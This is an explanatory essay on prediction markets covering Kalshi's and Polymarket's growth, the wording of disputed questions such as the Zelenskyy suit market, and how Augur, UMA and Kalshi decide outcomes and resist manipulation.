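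Sharps, who trade for profit on better analysis, prefer large markets because a 1% edge in a $1 billion market earns more than a 10% edge in a $50 million one. Without savers or gamblers, sharps would mostly have only each other to trade against, and the no-trade problem would return.

Some markets between professionals, such as those in currencies and options, are enormous. Whitaker and Mazlish argue that many of those traders are hedging, which means taking a position that pays out when their main business loses money. Both sides can gain from such a trade, as with insurance. But Whitaker and Mazlish thought that, for most of the risks companies care about, conventional financial markets already offered better hedges than prediction markets.

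They also did not think the law was the main obstacle. Election betting was legal in Britain, where bettors had about £12 million in play on the US presidential race, roughly as much as on a single cricket match. Kalshi could legally list questions on economics, science and the weather, but only ten of its contracts had traded more than $100,000. They did not expect prediction markets to grow much even if every legal barrier were removed, and said they would welcome being proved wrong.

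### The boom of 2024 to 2026

The forecast failed within months. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts the two companies' combined trading on the 2024 elections at about $8.5 billion. Many of the newcomers then left. Fortune (2025) found that daily downloads of the two companies' apps fell by well over 90% between October 2024 and June 2025. The essay would have predicted this for an exciting event with a fixed end.

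Then growth resumed, with sports. In September 2025 the two platforms together traded less than $5 billion, and by April 2026 their monthly volume had reached about $24 billion, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 Kalshi alone traded about $142 billion, as Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, reported. Pew's breakdown by topic runs from July 2024 to spring 2026:

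| Topic | Share of Kalshi's volume | Share of Polymarket's volume |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 39% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% |
| Politics | 4% | 32% |
| Everything else | 9% | 10% |

Polymarket has since become more like Kalshi, with sports making up most of its volume in July 2026.

About $68 billion of Kalshi's third-quarter volume involved parlays, bets that pay only if several results all come in. Kalshi, which calls them combos, introduced them in late September 2025. According to Legal Sports Report, they made up less than 5% of its sports volume for the first 11 weeks. Ramsey and Gouker (2026) found in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* that they were 61% of everything traded on the platform on the weekend of September 12, 2026. The newsletter Predicted counted the individual bets in a sample of 135,426 open parlays from May 2026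 and found that 99.89% were on sports. In principle, a combo could also link an election to an interest-rate decision and show how traders think the two are related.

These volumes greatly exaggerate how much money people risk. The usual measure counts every contract at the $1 it might pay, even if the buyer paid a fraction of a cent. On one Saturday in September 2026, Kalshi traded $3.01 billion by this measure, and long-shot parlays made up 38% of it. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that customers had staked only $4.1 million on those parlays. That is about a third of a cent per dollar of volume. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) estimated that customers had wagered about $7.1 billion on Kalshi's parlays since September 2025. If its estimates are right, they lost about 14 cents of every dollar they staked,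 including fees.

### How well the account held up

Whitaker and Mazlish were wrong about gamblers, and at least partly wrong about the law. Their own list of topics that US rules prohibited included gaming, and regulators had applied that ban to elections. Gamblers came once Kalshi could offer markets on elections and then sports. Companies, it turned out, could keep listing new questions with quick answers. The essayist Hanania, whom their essay had persuaded in 2024, later wrote that its main thesis had failed but much of its reasoning had held up.

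Professional traders followed the gamblers, as the essay's reasoning implies. Institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October 2026, up from $622.7 million in April (Chernikova, 2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*). The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that these institutions fall into three groups: market makers, firms that take the other side of parlays, and traders who exploit small bettors' habits, such as overpaying for long shots. All of them need someone less informed to trade with. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) found that professionals take most of the profits.

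Some real hedging takes place, but little of it can be documented. The Houston broker Greenlight Commodities first offered Kalshi's contracts to its power and gas clients. It expected a few small trades on natural gas storage but got none. Its first customer was an environmental hedge fund with an interest in California's carbon allowance auction. When Chernikova spoke to Greenlight, it had about five active clients, and its typical trade was $100,000 to $250,000. A director said every trade was a genuine hedge, but the firm generally doesn't know what else its clients own.

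The record is mixed for the questions that interested the early advocates. Financial and economic contracts made up less than 1% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026. Most of those topics had been legal all along, so the law can't explain their small share. But 1% of Kalshi's average monthly volume in the third quarter would be about $470 million, and even a fraction of that would be far more than its economic markets traded in 2024. Gamblers may therefore have brought some liquidity to these questions. At the brokerage Robinhood, non-sports contracts rose from 15% of trading in the second quarter to about 30% in the third, although the end of the World Cup may account for part of the increase.

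Long-dated questions are harder for the essay to explain. By early November 2026, people had already traded $3.1 billion on the 2028 elections, more than the $2.7 billion they had traded on the midterms, which suggests that they don't insist on quick results. However, the 2028 total counts every contract as a full dollar, including contracts on dozens of presidential candidates that sell for a cent or two. The presidential race is also the most famous election in the world. For both reasons, the total gives little hope that a question on, say, research policy in 2030 would attract much trading.

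### Did decentralization sink Augur?

*The Prediction Markets We Were Promised*, by Gensyn, a company that builds blockchain software for machine learning, blames Augur's problems on a bad combination of parts. It rejects the simplest reading of this history, that decentralization made Augur slow and awkward and that Polymarket succeeded by giving much of it up, and calls that reading the "Augur Post-Mortem Fallacy".

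Augur's 2015 plan included a program that would always quote a price, but by Gensyn's account the platform people used had an order book. Anyone could open a market, so a small number of traders were spread over hundreds of books, most of them empty. Letting people word questions freely led to duplicate and ambiguous questions, and the ambiguity caused disputes that delayed payment. Gensyn thinks later companies fixed each symptom by taking control themselves. Gensyn would instead let anyone list questions within a limited class that software can check, and guarantee liquidity with a market maker like Hanson's.

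Gensyn has a stake in the answer, but its account fits the empty markets of 2018 well. Kalshi's early years also support it. Kalshi had dollars, a normal website and questions chosen by staff, yet it was still small in May 2024, so centralization wasn't enough to attract traders. The weak point of Gensyn's design is that somebody must be willing to cover the market makers' losses. At b = $1,000, a market maker for each of the 1,200 markets on Augur in October 2018 could have lost up to $832,000 in total, about two-fifths of the open interest that Augur reported three months later.

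Polymarket's growth doesn't show whether entry costs or empty order books held Augur back, because Polymarket changed the currency, the blockchain, the sign-up, the matching and the choice of questions, and a presidential election followed. Records of where would-be Augur users gave up would be better evidence. If most quit during installation, entry costs were to blame, and a decentralized market with a better app might have done well. If most deposited money but left without trading, the problem was the empty order books. Blockchain records can show the second group but not the first, who never made a transaction.

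Augur Turbo and Omen should be studied in the same way, since their trades are also on public blockchains. Turbo had low fees and quick results. If its markets also had reasonable liquidity and people still stayed away, neither entry costs nor empty order books would be enough to explain why, and a lack of gamblers would seem more likely.

An experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly. A busy platform could let its customers write questions, give a random half of those questions a fixed subsidy, and compare both halves with staff-written questions on the same topics and deadlines. Everyone would use the same app and currency. If the subsidized customer questions attracted about as many traders as the staff's, Gensyn would be right that open listing can work when someone pays for liquidity. If traders still traded only the staff's questions, the open listing itself would be driving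 them away.

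## Writing a question that can be settled

Gensyn blames careless wording by Augur's users for many of that platform's disputes, but questions written by bookmakers and paid staff cause disputes too. At the 2014 Super Bowl, gamblers could bet on the color of the Gatorade that would be dumped on the winning coach. Rahman and colleagues recount that the coach was drenched twice, in different colors, and bettors contested the result. Nobody doubted what had happened, but the bet had no rule for two colors, so a human referee, a regulated exchange or a vote of token holders would have had to invent one.

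### Zelenskyy's suit

In February 2025, a reporter in the Oval Office asked Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy why he wasn't wearing a suit. He said he would wear one after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* adds that the Ukrainian word he used, *kostyum*, can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit. In April, Polymarket opened a market on whether he would wear a suit before June. Given his answer, this was close to a bet on the war ending by then, and Yes traded at about 6 cents that month.

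On May 28, Zelenskyy wore a black jacket and trousers in Berlin. Holders of the UMA token, who vote on disputed answers, decided that this was not a suit. Polymarket's next market covered May 22 to June 30. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces its rules, which required authentic pictures taken and released within that period and ruled out AI-generated images. The rules named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the source but didn't define a suit.

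On June 24, Zelenskyy wore much the same outfit to a NATO summit in The Hague. Most outlets covering the event called it a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. People who bet Yes argued that only the media's opinion counted under the rules. Those who bet No replied that the jacket was more stylized than a suit jacket, that Zelenskyy wore no tie, and that UMA's voters had already rejected a similar outfit. A menswear expert told Wired that the clothes met the technical definition of a suit, but most people wouldn't think of them as one.

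In Vuk Digital's *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025), Calvin Hamilton, who campaigned for Yes, collected about 50 examples of the press coverage. The list is strong evidence for his side, though weaker than he claims, because some outlets hedged, as Reuters did with "suit-style jackets". On the morning of July 1, Polymarket announced that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed a suit. A first answer of Yes failed that week, and the market resolved to No after nine days of disputes.

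By then the Zelenskyy suit market had traded $242 million, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. More than 57% of that came in the last six days, after the period the question covered had ended. Those traders were betting on how other people would interpret the question's wording, so the price was no longer a forecast about Zelenskyy.

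Many losing bettors accused large UMA holders of rigging the vote. Hamilton also criticized the voting system, but he put nearly all the blame on Polymarket for failing to define a suit. Polymarket seems to have learned from such cases. Rahman and colleagues found that a later market, on whether Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug, included a whole paragraph defining a hug.

### When the sources disagree

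The dispute over Venezuela's July 2024 presidential election was about which source to believe. The electoral council, which is aligned with President Nicolás Maduro, declared that he had won about 51% of the vote against 44% for Edmundo González. The opposition and several foreign leaders rejected the count, and independent exit polls indicated that González had won, as GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* reported.

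Polymarket's rules named official information from Venezuela as the "primary resolution source" but added that a consensus of credible reporting "will also suffice". They didn't specify which took precedence if the two conflicted. Maduro's price rose to 95 cents after the council's announcement, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*, but UMA's voters then chose González, so anyone who had bought Maduro at that price lost their whole stake. Rekt says the decision contradicted both the official information and a "global consensus". It did contradict the official information, but the foreign objections make the claim of a global consensus hard to accept.

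Other sites reached the opposite answer on the same election. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* compares their wording. Manifold, where people trade with play money, asked which candidate the electoral council would declare the winner. The answer was clearly Maduro, even if the count was fraudulent. Metaculus, a forecasting site without trading, also resolved to Maduro, but its rule accepted official results "or other credible sources", which is nearly as loose as Polymarket's. Before the election, a reader might have mistaken differences between the three sites' forecasts for disagreement about how Venezuelans would vote, when the questions were different.

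After the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether the Fordow nuclear facility had been destroyed, but there was no reliable source to settle the question. Rahman and colleagues report that the US and Iran gave different accounts and that no neutral party could get into the site. They suggest either avoiding such questions or adding an "unverified" outcome. With the added outcome, traders can still bet on the question, but they must also forecast whether inspectors will get in.

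Polymarket's rule for the 2024 US presidential election was much better because it covered the case where the sources disagreed. Fortune (2024) reported that the market would resolve once the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. If they never agreed, it would stay open and pay out on whoever was inaugurated. In that case, winners might have had to wait until late January for their money.

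### Ties, hidden assumptions and deadlines

A market on whether Zelenskyy would be TIME magazine's Person of the Year for 2022 had no rule for ties. TIME named both Zelenskyy and "the spirit of Ukraine", so bettors disputed whether he was *the* Person of the Year. Rahman and colleagues recommend checking questions for words such as "first", "primary" and "majority", and then either stating what happens in a tie or adding a "multiple" outcome.

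Some questions depend on a fact that nobody has checked. One Polymarket bet on a divorce depended on the couple being legally married. If they weren't, they could separate for good without divorcing, and a bettor who had correctly predicted the breakup would lose.

A date can be ambiguous too. By early March 2026, traders had put more than $115 million on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by February 28. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported that they were still arguing over the timing of the attack days later. A question like this needs a deadline with an hour and a time zone, and the rules should specify whether the event or its announcement must come before that deadline.

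### Augur's invalid markets

In 2019, some traders on Augur made money by deliberately exploiting badly worded questions. If a question had no valid answer, the people reporting the outcome could declare the market invalid, and every outcome then paid the same amount. In a yes-or-no market, each outcome paid half of the full payout.

Suppose a trader drafts a question about the price of ether at midnight on March 31 but sets reporting to begin at noon that day. Nobody can know the answer when reporting starts, so the market should end as invalid. Other traders read only the title, think Yes is 90% likely and pay 90 cents a share for it. The drafter takes the other side, buying No for 10 cents a share. An invalid market pays 50 cents for each Yes or No share, so the drafter gains 40 cents a share at the expense of the traders who bought Yes.

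The trap worked best on questions that looked nearly certain, since the profit per share was 50 cents minus the price of the cheaper share. The reporters didn't have to cheat, because "invalid" was the correct answer. Augur kept the deposit of anyone who created an invalid market, but the trading profit could exceed it. In its second version, Augur made Invalid an outcome that people could buy. Careful readers could then earn money by finding a problem in the rules, and everyone else could see from a high Invalid price that there was one.

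### How often people challenge an answer

Most questions are settled without a formal challenge. Mahrous and Di Pietro found challenges in 1,634 (0.31%) of the 529,408 Polymarket markets for which they had dispute records. But disputed markets accounted for 5.8% of the trading volume in their whole sample. Larger stakes give people more reason to challenge an answer, and the suit market suggests that a dispute can also attract a great deal of trading.

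Challenges were more common where somebody had to interpret words:

| Where the answer comes from | Markets | Share challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry reference | 475 | 3.79% |

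The last rate is based on only 18 disputes. After adjusting for topic and date, Mahrous and Di Pietro found that the odds of a challenge were about five times as high for markets without an identifiable source as for those using an automatic feed. They also matched disputed markets with undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. In this comparison, each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, so a market with rules five grades harder to read would have about 2.8 times the odds.

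These associations don't prove that simpler prose prevents disputes. A complicated subject may need complicated rules and also be easier to argue about. Similarly, markets with at least one clause for a special case, such as a postponement or tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, probably because drafters add these clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with such clauses, those covering more cases had fewer disputes.

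Not every challenge is about wording. Markets on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall in 15 minutes had very plain questions, but they were challenged at a rate of 0.40%, slightly above average. The rate was 1.00% for markets on what Trump and other political figures would say.

An editor could use such patterns to choose which drafts to check before launch. Reviewing the 5% that Mahrous and Di Pietro's model rated riskiest would have covered 27% of the disputed markets. About 98 of every 100 of those drafts would never have had a dispute, so the model would be a poor way to reject questions automatically.

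### Clarifications after trading begins

When a problem emerges in an open market, Polymarket can publish a clarification, an official note on how to read the rules. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts 1,549 such notes from question creators through November 2025, on 1,350 of 185,550 questions (about 0.7%).

Nechepurenko paired each note with the matching request to the oracle, counting some notes twice because a challenge can create a second request. In 83% of these pairs, the note came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. Newer Polymarket markets send the request when they open, so most notes arrived while people could already hold shares. In another 6%, the note came after a challenge had reset the question but before anyone proposed a new answer. This timing doesn't show whether the notes changed any outcome or caused any dispute.

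A clarification of a market's rules can hurt traders who relied on a different reading, even if they read the rules carefully. Suppose Ana has a standing offer to buy Yes shares at 60 cents, and a clarification makes them worth about 20 cents. A faster trader sells shares to her at 60 cents before she sees it, and she loses about 40 cents on each. To prevent this, Polymarket can announce a clarification in advance, publish it at a fixed time of day and cancel standing orders first. These steps don't help someone who already owns Yes shares.

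In January 2026, after US forces captured Maduro, many traders expected a $10.5 million market on whether the US would invade Venezuela to resolve to Yes. Polymarket said that only an offensive intended to control part of the country would count, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'*. That is a reasonable definition of an invasion, but people who had already bet on the ordinary meaning of the word lost their money.

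Late notes also raise the question of who decides the outcome. In one dispute, Polymarket waited until an hour before UMA's vote to say that voters could use information published after the market's deadline. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* records complaints that the company should have left the matter to the voters. But without the note, each voter would have had to guess what the company meant.

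### Drafting at Kalshi and Metaculus

Kalshi, as a regulated exchange, has to file a contract's terms with the CFTC before listing it. The filing works like a form, with separate entries for what is measured, the source agency, the payment condition and the expiration date. One filing can serve as a template for many contracts with different numbers or names. The format suits an inflation figure or a city's high temperature, where an agency publishes one number on a known date, but it can't supply a trustworthy source for a disputed election.

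Metaculus separates a question's background from its resolution criteria and puts awkward cases in a section called "fine print". Moderators review users' drafts before publication. If a question later proves unanswerable, Metaculus can annul it, and nobody gets a score. The forecasters have wasted some effort but lost no money.

An exchange has to give the money to someone. Polymarket can pay 50 cents on each share, and about 0.4% of Mahrous and Di Pietro's markets settled that way or in some other unusual way. If the market on the mayor's election had paid 50 cents, Chloe would have lost 20 cents on the share she bought for 70, and Ben would have gained 4 cents on the one he bought for 46. Even an even split moves money from one trader to another, so a company that takes real money has more reason to get the wording right at the start.

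### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a newspaper wants a forecast on whether traffic will improve under the new mayor. Nobody could settle the question as it stands, because "traffic" might mean speed, crowding or accidents, and "improve" has no starting point. A usable version might be:

> This market resolves to Yes if the average travel time on the ring road, on weekdays between 7 and 9 a.m., is at least 5% lower next October than this October. The source is the city transport department's first published figure for each month. Later revisions do not count. If the department has not published both figures by noon local time on December 31 next year, the market resolves to No.

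"At least" settles what happens if the fall is exactly 5%, and the sentence on revisions prevents an argument over which figure to use. The last sentence deals with the hidden assumption that the department will keep publishing its figures, but it also gives anyone holding No shares a reason to hope the department stops.

The new question has lost much of the old one's meaning. Drivers might move to side streets, which would speed up the ring road but make neighborhoods worse. A factory might close, cutting traffic for reasons unrelated to the mayor. The department also works for the mayor, who could make the figures look better by scheduling roadworks for November.

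The loss of meaning affects the forecast. Suppose there is a 70% chance that most commuters will think traffic has improved. If they do, there is an 80% chance that the ring road passes the test, and if they don't, there is still a 10% chance. The contract is then worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59 cents. A reader who takes 59% as the chance of better traffic is 11 points too low, even though the price is exactly right for the ring-road question. Extra questions on side streets and bus delays would recover some of the meaning, but each one needs its own traders and liquidity.

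A later Polymarket market asked whether Zelenskyy would wear "a suit and tie" at his next meeting with Trump, which is easier to judge but even further from the question of peace. In 2026 Polymarket asked about peace directly, in a market on a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran. The Next Web's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* reported in June that the announced deal sounded permanent, but its terms set up a 60-day framework. Traders disputed the meaning of "permanent", and some later threatened to sue over the ruling.

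## How platforms decide what happened

However well a question is worded, somebody still has to report the answer, and that report determines who gets paid. On Kalshi, the company's staff report it. Augur and Polymarket didn't want to rely on a company's staff, so they let outsiders report outcomes and other outsiders challenge those reports. On both platforms, holders of a token decide any dispute that goes far enough. Augur and Polymarket differ most in what happens to token holders who lie and get the false outcome accepted.

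### Augur: doubling bonds and a fork

Augur's token is called Reputation, or REP. Peterson and Krug write that in the platform's second version, whoever creates a market also chooses someone to report its outcome. If Augur had listed the mayor's election, this reporter would have had 24 hours after the market's end time to announce a result, backed by a deposit of REP. If the reporter had missed the deadline, the market's creator would have lost the deposit, and anyone could have reported the result instead.

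Suppose the mayor wins but the reporter announces a loss, with 10 REP at stake. Holders of REP can dispute this by putting up a bond on a different answer, and they can pool their tokens to do so. The size of the bond is

B = 2A − 3S

where A is the total staked on all answers so far, and S is the amount already on the answer that the disputers favor. Overturning the first report takes 2 × 10 − 3 × 0 = 20 REP. If the other side fights back, the bonds grow quickly:

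| Step | Leading answer | New stake | Total on Yes | Total on No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | No | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Dispute 1 | Yes | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Dispute 2 | No | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Dispute 3 | Yes | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Dispute 4 | No | 120 | 80 | 160 |

After each successful dispute, the leading answer has twice as much REP behind it as the other. It becomes final unless someone overturns it in the next round. Early rounds last up to a day, and later ones up to a week. Augur then takes the losing side's stake, destroys a fifth of it and gives the rest to the winners. If Yes wins after the third dispute, the winners share 32 of the losers' 40 REP, a 40% return on the 80 they staked. Anyone who can afford the bond therefore has a good reason to correct a false answer.

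Once a bond exceeds 0.02% of all REP, the next dispute has to wait for a new weekly window, so that honest holders have time to raise the money. Seven more doublings, or about seven weeks, bring the bond to 2.5% of all REP, which triggers a fork.

In a fork, Augur splits into copies, one for each possible answer, including Invalid. REP holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one copy, and they can't reverse the move. The disputed market pays out according to the answer whose copy receives the most REP. Every other unsettled market on Augur has to wait until the fork ends. Peterson and Krug called forking "the nuclear option" and expected it to be rare.

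Augur's designers counted on people staying honest because of the threat of a fork, which would split the platform into copies with different outcomes. Traders presumably won't bet in a copy that records a false outcome, so Augur's token, REP, should earn no fees there and be worth almost nothing. This holds even if the liars move more tokens than everyone else and their answer stands. Augur can therefore punish a dishonest majority, provided that traders abandon the false copy.

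### When a false answer pays

For any system of this kind, an attack is profitable whenever

gain in the market > stake lost + fall in the value of the attacker's remaining tokens

In an example with invented numbers, the mayor has won, so No shares are nearly worthless, and an attacker buys 4 million of them for $200,000. If token holders declare that the mayor lost, these shares pay $4 million, a gain of $3.8 million. The attacker already owns the $10 million worth of tokens needed to control the vote.

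| What happens to the tokens | Cost to the attacker | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls 20% | $2 million | $1.8 million profit |
| Price falls 50% | $5 million | $1.2 million loss |
| The system confiscates them | $10 million | $6.2 million loss |

Without confiscation, the attacker's loss depends on how far the price falls, which nobody knows in advance. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also object to relying on the price because the fall is unrelated to how much the attacker gained from a particular market and doesn't compensate the traders who lost money.

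Augur's white paper has an exact version of the condition. A fork produces the true answer if more than half of all REP moves to the true copy, or if

I_a + I_p < (P − P_f) × S × M

The left side is the most an attacker could gain. I_a is the open interest in Augur's unsettled markets, all of which a successful attacker could settle falsely. I_p is the money in outside markets that copy Augur's answers without paying its fees, which Peterson and Krug call parasitic. The right side is the least an attack could cost. M is the number of REP tokens, and S is the fraction that moves to the true copy. The attacker has to move at least as many tokens to the false copy, where each one drops in value from P to P_f.

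Peterson and Krug assume that tokens in the false copy are worth nothing, that about half of all REP moves to the true copy, and that parasitic markets hold at most half as much money as Augur's own. The condition then becomes 1.5 × I_a < 0.5 × P × M, so all REP together must be worth at least three times Augur's open interest. If unsettled markets hold $10 million, REP must be worth at least $30 million. Augur aims for five times the open interest as a safety margin and raises its fees when REP is worth less than that.

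This protection is expensive. If REP holders want a 10% annual return and fees are their only income, keeping REP's total value at three times the open interest requires yearly fees equal to 30% of the open interest. At Augur's default fee of 1% of payouts, the money in its markets would have to turn over 30 times a year. That might be possible with weekly football matches, but not with questions that take a year or more to settle.

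The white paper also concedes that nobody can measure the parasitic markets, so nobody can be certain that the condition holds. Another weakness it acknowledges is that open interest can jump before a big sporting event, but Augur adjusts its fees only once a week.

### UMA's optimistic oracle

Polymarket has used UMA's much quicker process for most of its markets. After the mayor's election, somebody proposes Yes and puts up a deposit, typically $750. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone who disagrees then has two hours to challenge the answer by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out and the proposer gets the deposit back with a small reward. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the deposit.

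The first challenge resets the question, and somebody proposes an answer again. Only a second challenge sends the question to a vote by holders of the UMA token. They have 24 to 48 hours to debate the evidence on Discord, a chat service, and then about 48 hours to vote. The dispute takes four to six days in total.

Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has staked, and an answer needs 65% of the vote to win. UMA hides the votes until the voting period ends, then pays voters who match the final result and penalizes those who don't. Unlike Augur, UMA has no fork, so an attacker who wins the vote keeps their stake, and the honest minority pays the penalty. The "stake lost" in the condition above is therefore zero, so only a fall in the token's price can make the attack unprofitable.

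The reset is useful because many challenges involve simple mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they examined were to answers proposed before the time specified in the rules. After a reset, a new answer usually arrives quickly. In data through November 2025, Nechepurenko found median waits of 5 to 48 minutes, depending on which version of Polymarket's contracts the market used.

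Nechepurenko also counted every step of the process over that period:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests for an answer | 184,148 |
| Proposed answers | 159,447 |
| Challenges | 1,604 |
| Settled requests | 159,133 |

About 1% of proposals were challenged. Mahrous and Di Pietro found a lower rate, 0.31%, but they counted markets instead of proposals, and most of their markets were from 2026. Neither rate shows how many unchallenged answers were false, because an error that nobody notices within two hours goes unchallenged, just as a correct answer does. Although challenges are rare, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, put the combined trading volume of disputed markets at $972 million by October 2025.

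### Why voters may ignore the evidence

UMA's voters earn money by matching the final result, even when that result is wrong. Suppose a small token holder is certain the correct answer is No, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the largest holders will make Yes win. A vote on the winning side earns $10, and a vote on the losing side costs $10. Voting Yes is worth 0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $10 = $4 on average, and voting No is worth −$4. Evidence about what happened affects the voter's decision only if it changes their guess about how everyone else will vote.

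Economists call this a Keynesian beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces that other readers would pick. It usually works well enough for prediction markets because the truth is the easiest thing for strangers to agree on. If the mayor won and every newspaper reported it, each person voting on the outcome can expect the others to vote that way. Rahman and colleagues explain that the process breaks down when large holders visibly back a false answer early on. Secret ballots help, but large holders can still announce how they intend to vote during the debate beforehand.

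Voters have another reason to be honest, since a scandal would reduce the value of their tokens. But someone with 0.1% of the tokens is unlikely to change the result, so voting honestly does little to protect the price. A holder with 10% has more influence and more to lose from a scandal, but may also gain much more from a false outcome.

### The Ukrainian mineral deal

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Users had traded about $7 million on it. The two governments hadn't reached an agreement when somebody proposed Yes as the answer. Other users challenged it, and the question went to UMA's token holders, who voted for Yes. The market then paid out on that answer. Liu and colleagues use the case as their main example of a false settlement, because public evidence showed that the event had not happened.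 The two countries signed a minerals agreement on April 30, a month after the market's deadline.

Polymarket said the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules, but it refused to refund traders because it didn't consider this a market failure. Its smart contracts had worked as designed, paying whichever side UMA's voters chose, so people who had correctly bet on No lost their money.

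Critics accused one large holder of casting about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. If so, the holder still needed many votes from others to reach 65%. Some of the other Yes voters may have followed the holder to avoid a penalty, and others may have had their own bets on Yes or read the question differently. Rahman and colleagues cite the case as an example of honest voters afraid to oppose a large holder. That is plausible, but the vote totals can't show why people voted as they did.

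By 2026, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, according to Rahman and colleagues. Those 13 wallets could therefore decide any dispute if they voted together. They may belong to fewer than 13 people, since one person can own several wallets. Rahman and colleagues also warn of a possible spiral in which a successful attack lowers the token's price, making the next attack cheaper.

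Some voters have a financial interest in the outcome. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports on a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some of the UMA holders who ruled on disputes had also bet on the same markets. This doesn't prove that they voted dishonestly, because someone who bet on the right answer would also vote for it. But a court wouldn't let a juror bet on the verdict, and conflicts among UMA's voters are hard to police because most of them are anonymous. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of deciding outcomes is open to manipulation.

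### Limiting who can propose an answer

In August 2025, UMA limited who could propose outcomes for Polymarket's questions to an approved list of 37 addresses (Catenaa, *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes*, 2025). According to Nechepurenko's August 2026 paper, Polymarket's documentation still says anyone can propose an outcome, but UMA's documentation describes a default list of approved proposers.

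A $750 deposit is a weak deterrent when anyone can propose an outcome. Suppose someone pays $400 for 20,000 shares in an outcome that didn't happen, then proposes that it did. If nobody challenges the proposal within two hours, the shares pay $20,000. If somebody does, the proposer loses the $750 deposit and the $400. The scheme is profitable on average if the chance that nobody challenges it is more than about 5.5%. On a busy market, traders on the other side will be watching, but many of Polymarket's markets have few traders.

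The approved list should reduce premature and careless proposals, and it might have prevented the mineral-deal dispute by stopping the early Yes proposal. It doesn't change who votes once a dispute begins. Critics said the list made the system more centralized. Others argued that clearer market rules would do more to prevent disputes, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*.

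### Data feeds

Polymarket uses a price feed, instead of proposals and votes, to resolve its markets on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down. The feed comes from Chainlink, a network that supplies outside data to blockchains. It reports an average price over a short period, once at the start of the contract and once at the end. A fixed rule then resolves the market to Up if the second average is equal to or higher than the first.

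An attacker can still try to change the price itself. Rahman and colleagues cite research that found signs of this in short-term Bitcoin markets, where somebody seems to have moved the price just before settlement. The feed would then accurately report a manipulated price. Using an average makes the attack more expensive because the attacker has to hold the price up for longer. As in a token vote, the attack is profitable if the gain on the contract exceeds the cost of moving the price.

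Feeds also suit only the narrow range of questions that a program can settle, such as which of two prices is higher. A person has to judge whether a statement by two governments amounts to a deal.

A platform can settle a market using the market's own price instead of an outside source, so that a share wins if it trades above 99 cents for long enough. Rahman and colleagues think this rule is too fragile to use alone. People holding shares in the wrong outcome could trade them among themselves above 99 cents until those shares won. Others could delay the payout by repeatedly selling a few shares in the correct outcome for less.

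### Decisions by Kalshi's staff

Kalshi's staff decide outcomes themselves. This works for any kind of question, and nobody can take over the decision by buying a token. Unlike a bookmaker, the exchange doesn't lose money when a customer wins. Liu and colleagues rate this approach highly for correcting honest errors and preventing manipulation, though that assumes the operator is honest and competent. They say its main drawback is that employees have to attend to every market.

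Traders don't always accept the result. In February 2026, Kalshi had a market on who would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage during Bad Bunny's set, but it wasn't clear whether she had sung. Kalshi judged the outcome too ambiguous to call and settled her contract at its last traded price, paying 26 cents for each Yes share and 74 cents for each No share. Polymarket resolved a similar market to Yes.

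Kalshi's solution avoided choosing a winner, but it paid traders according to what other traders had believed. A trader who bought Yes for 10 cents made money, while one who bought it for 60 cents lost more than half their stake, although both made the same prediction. Using this method often would also give traders a reason to manipulate the last price whenever they expected an ambiguous result.

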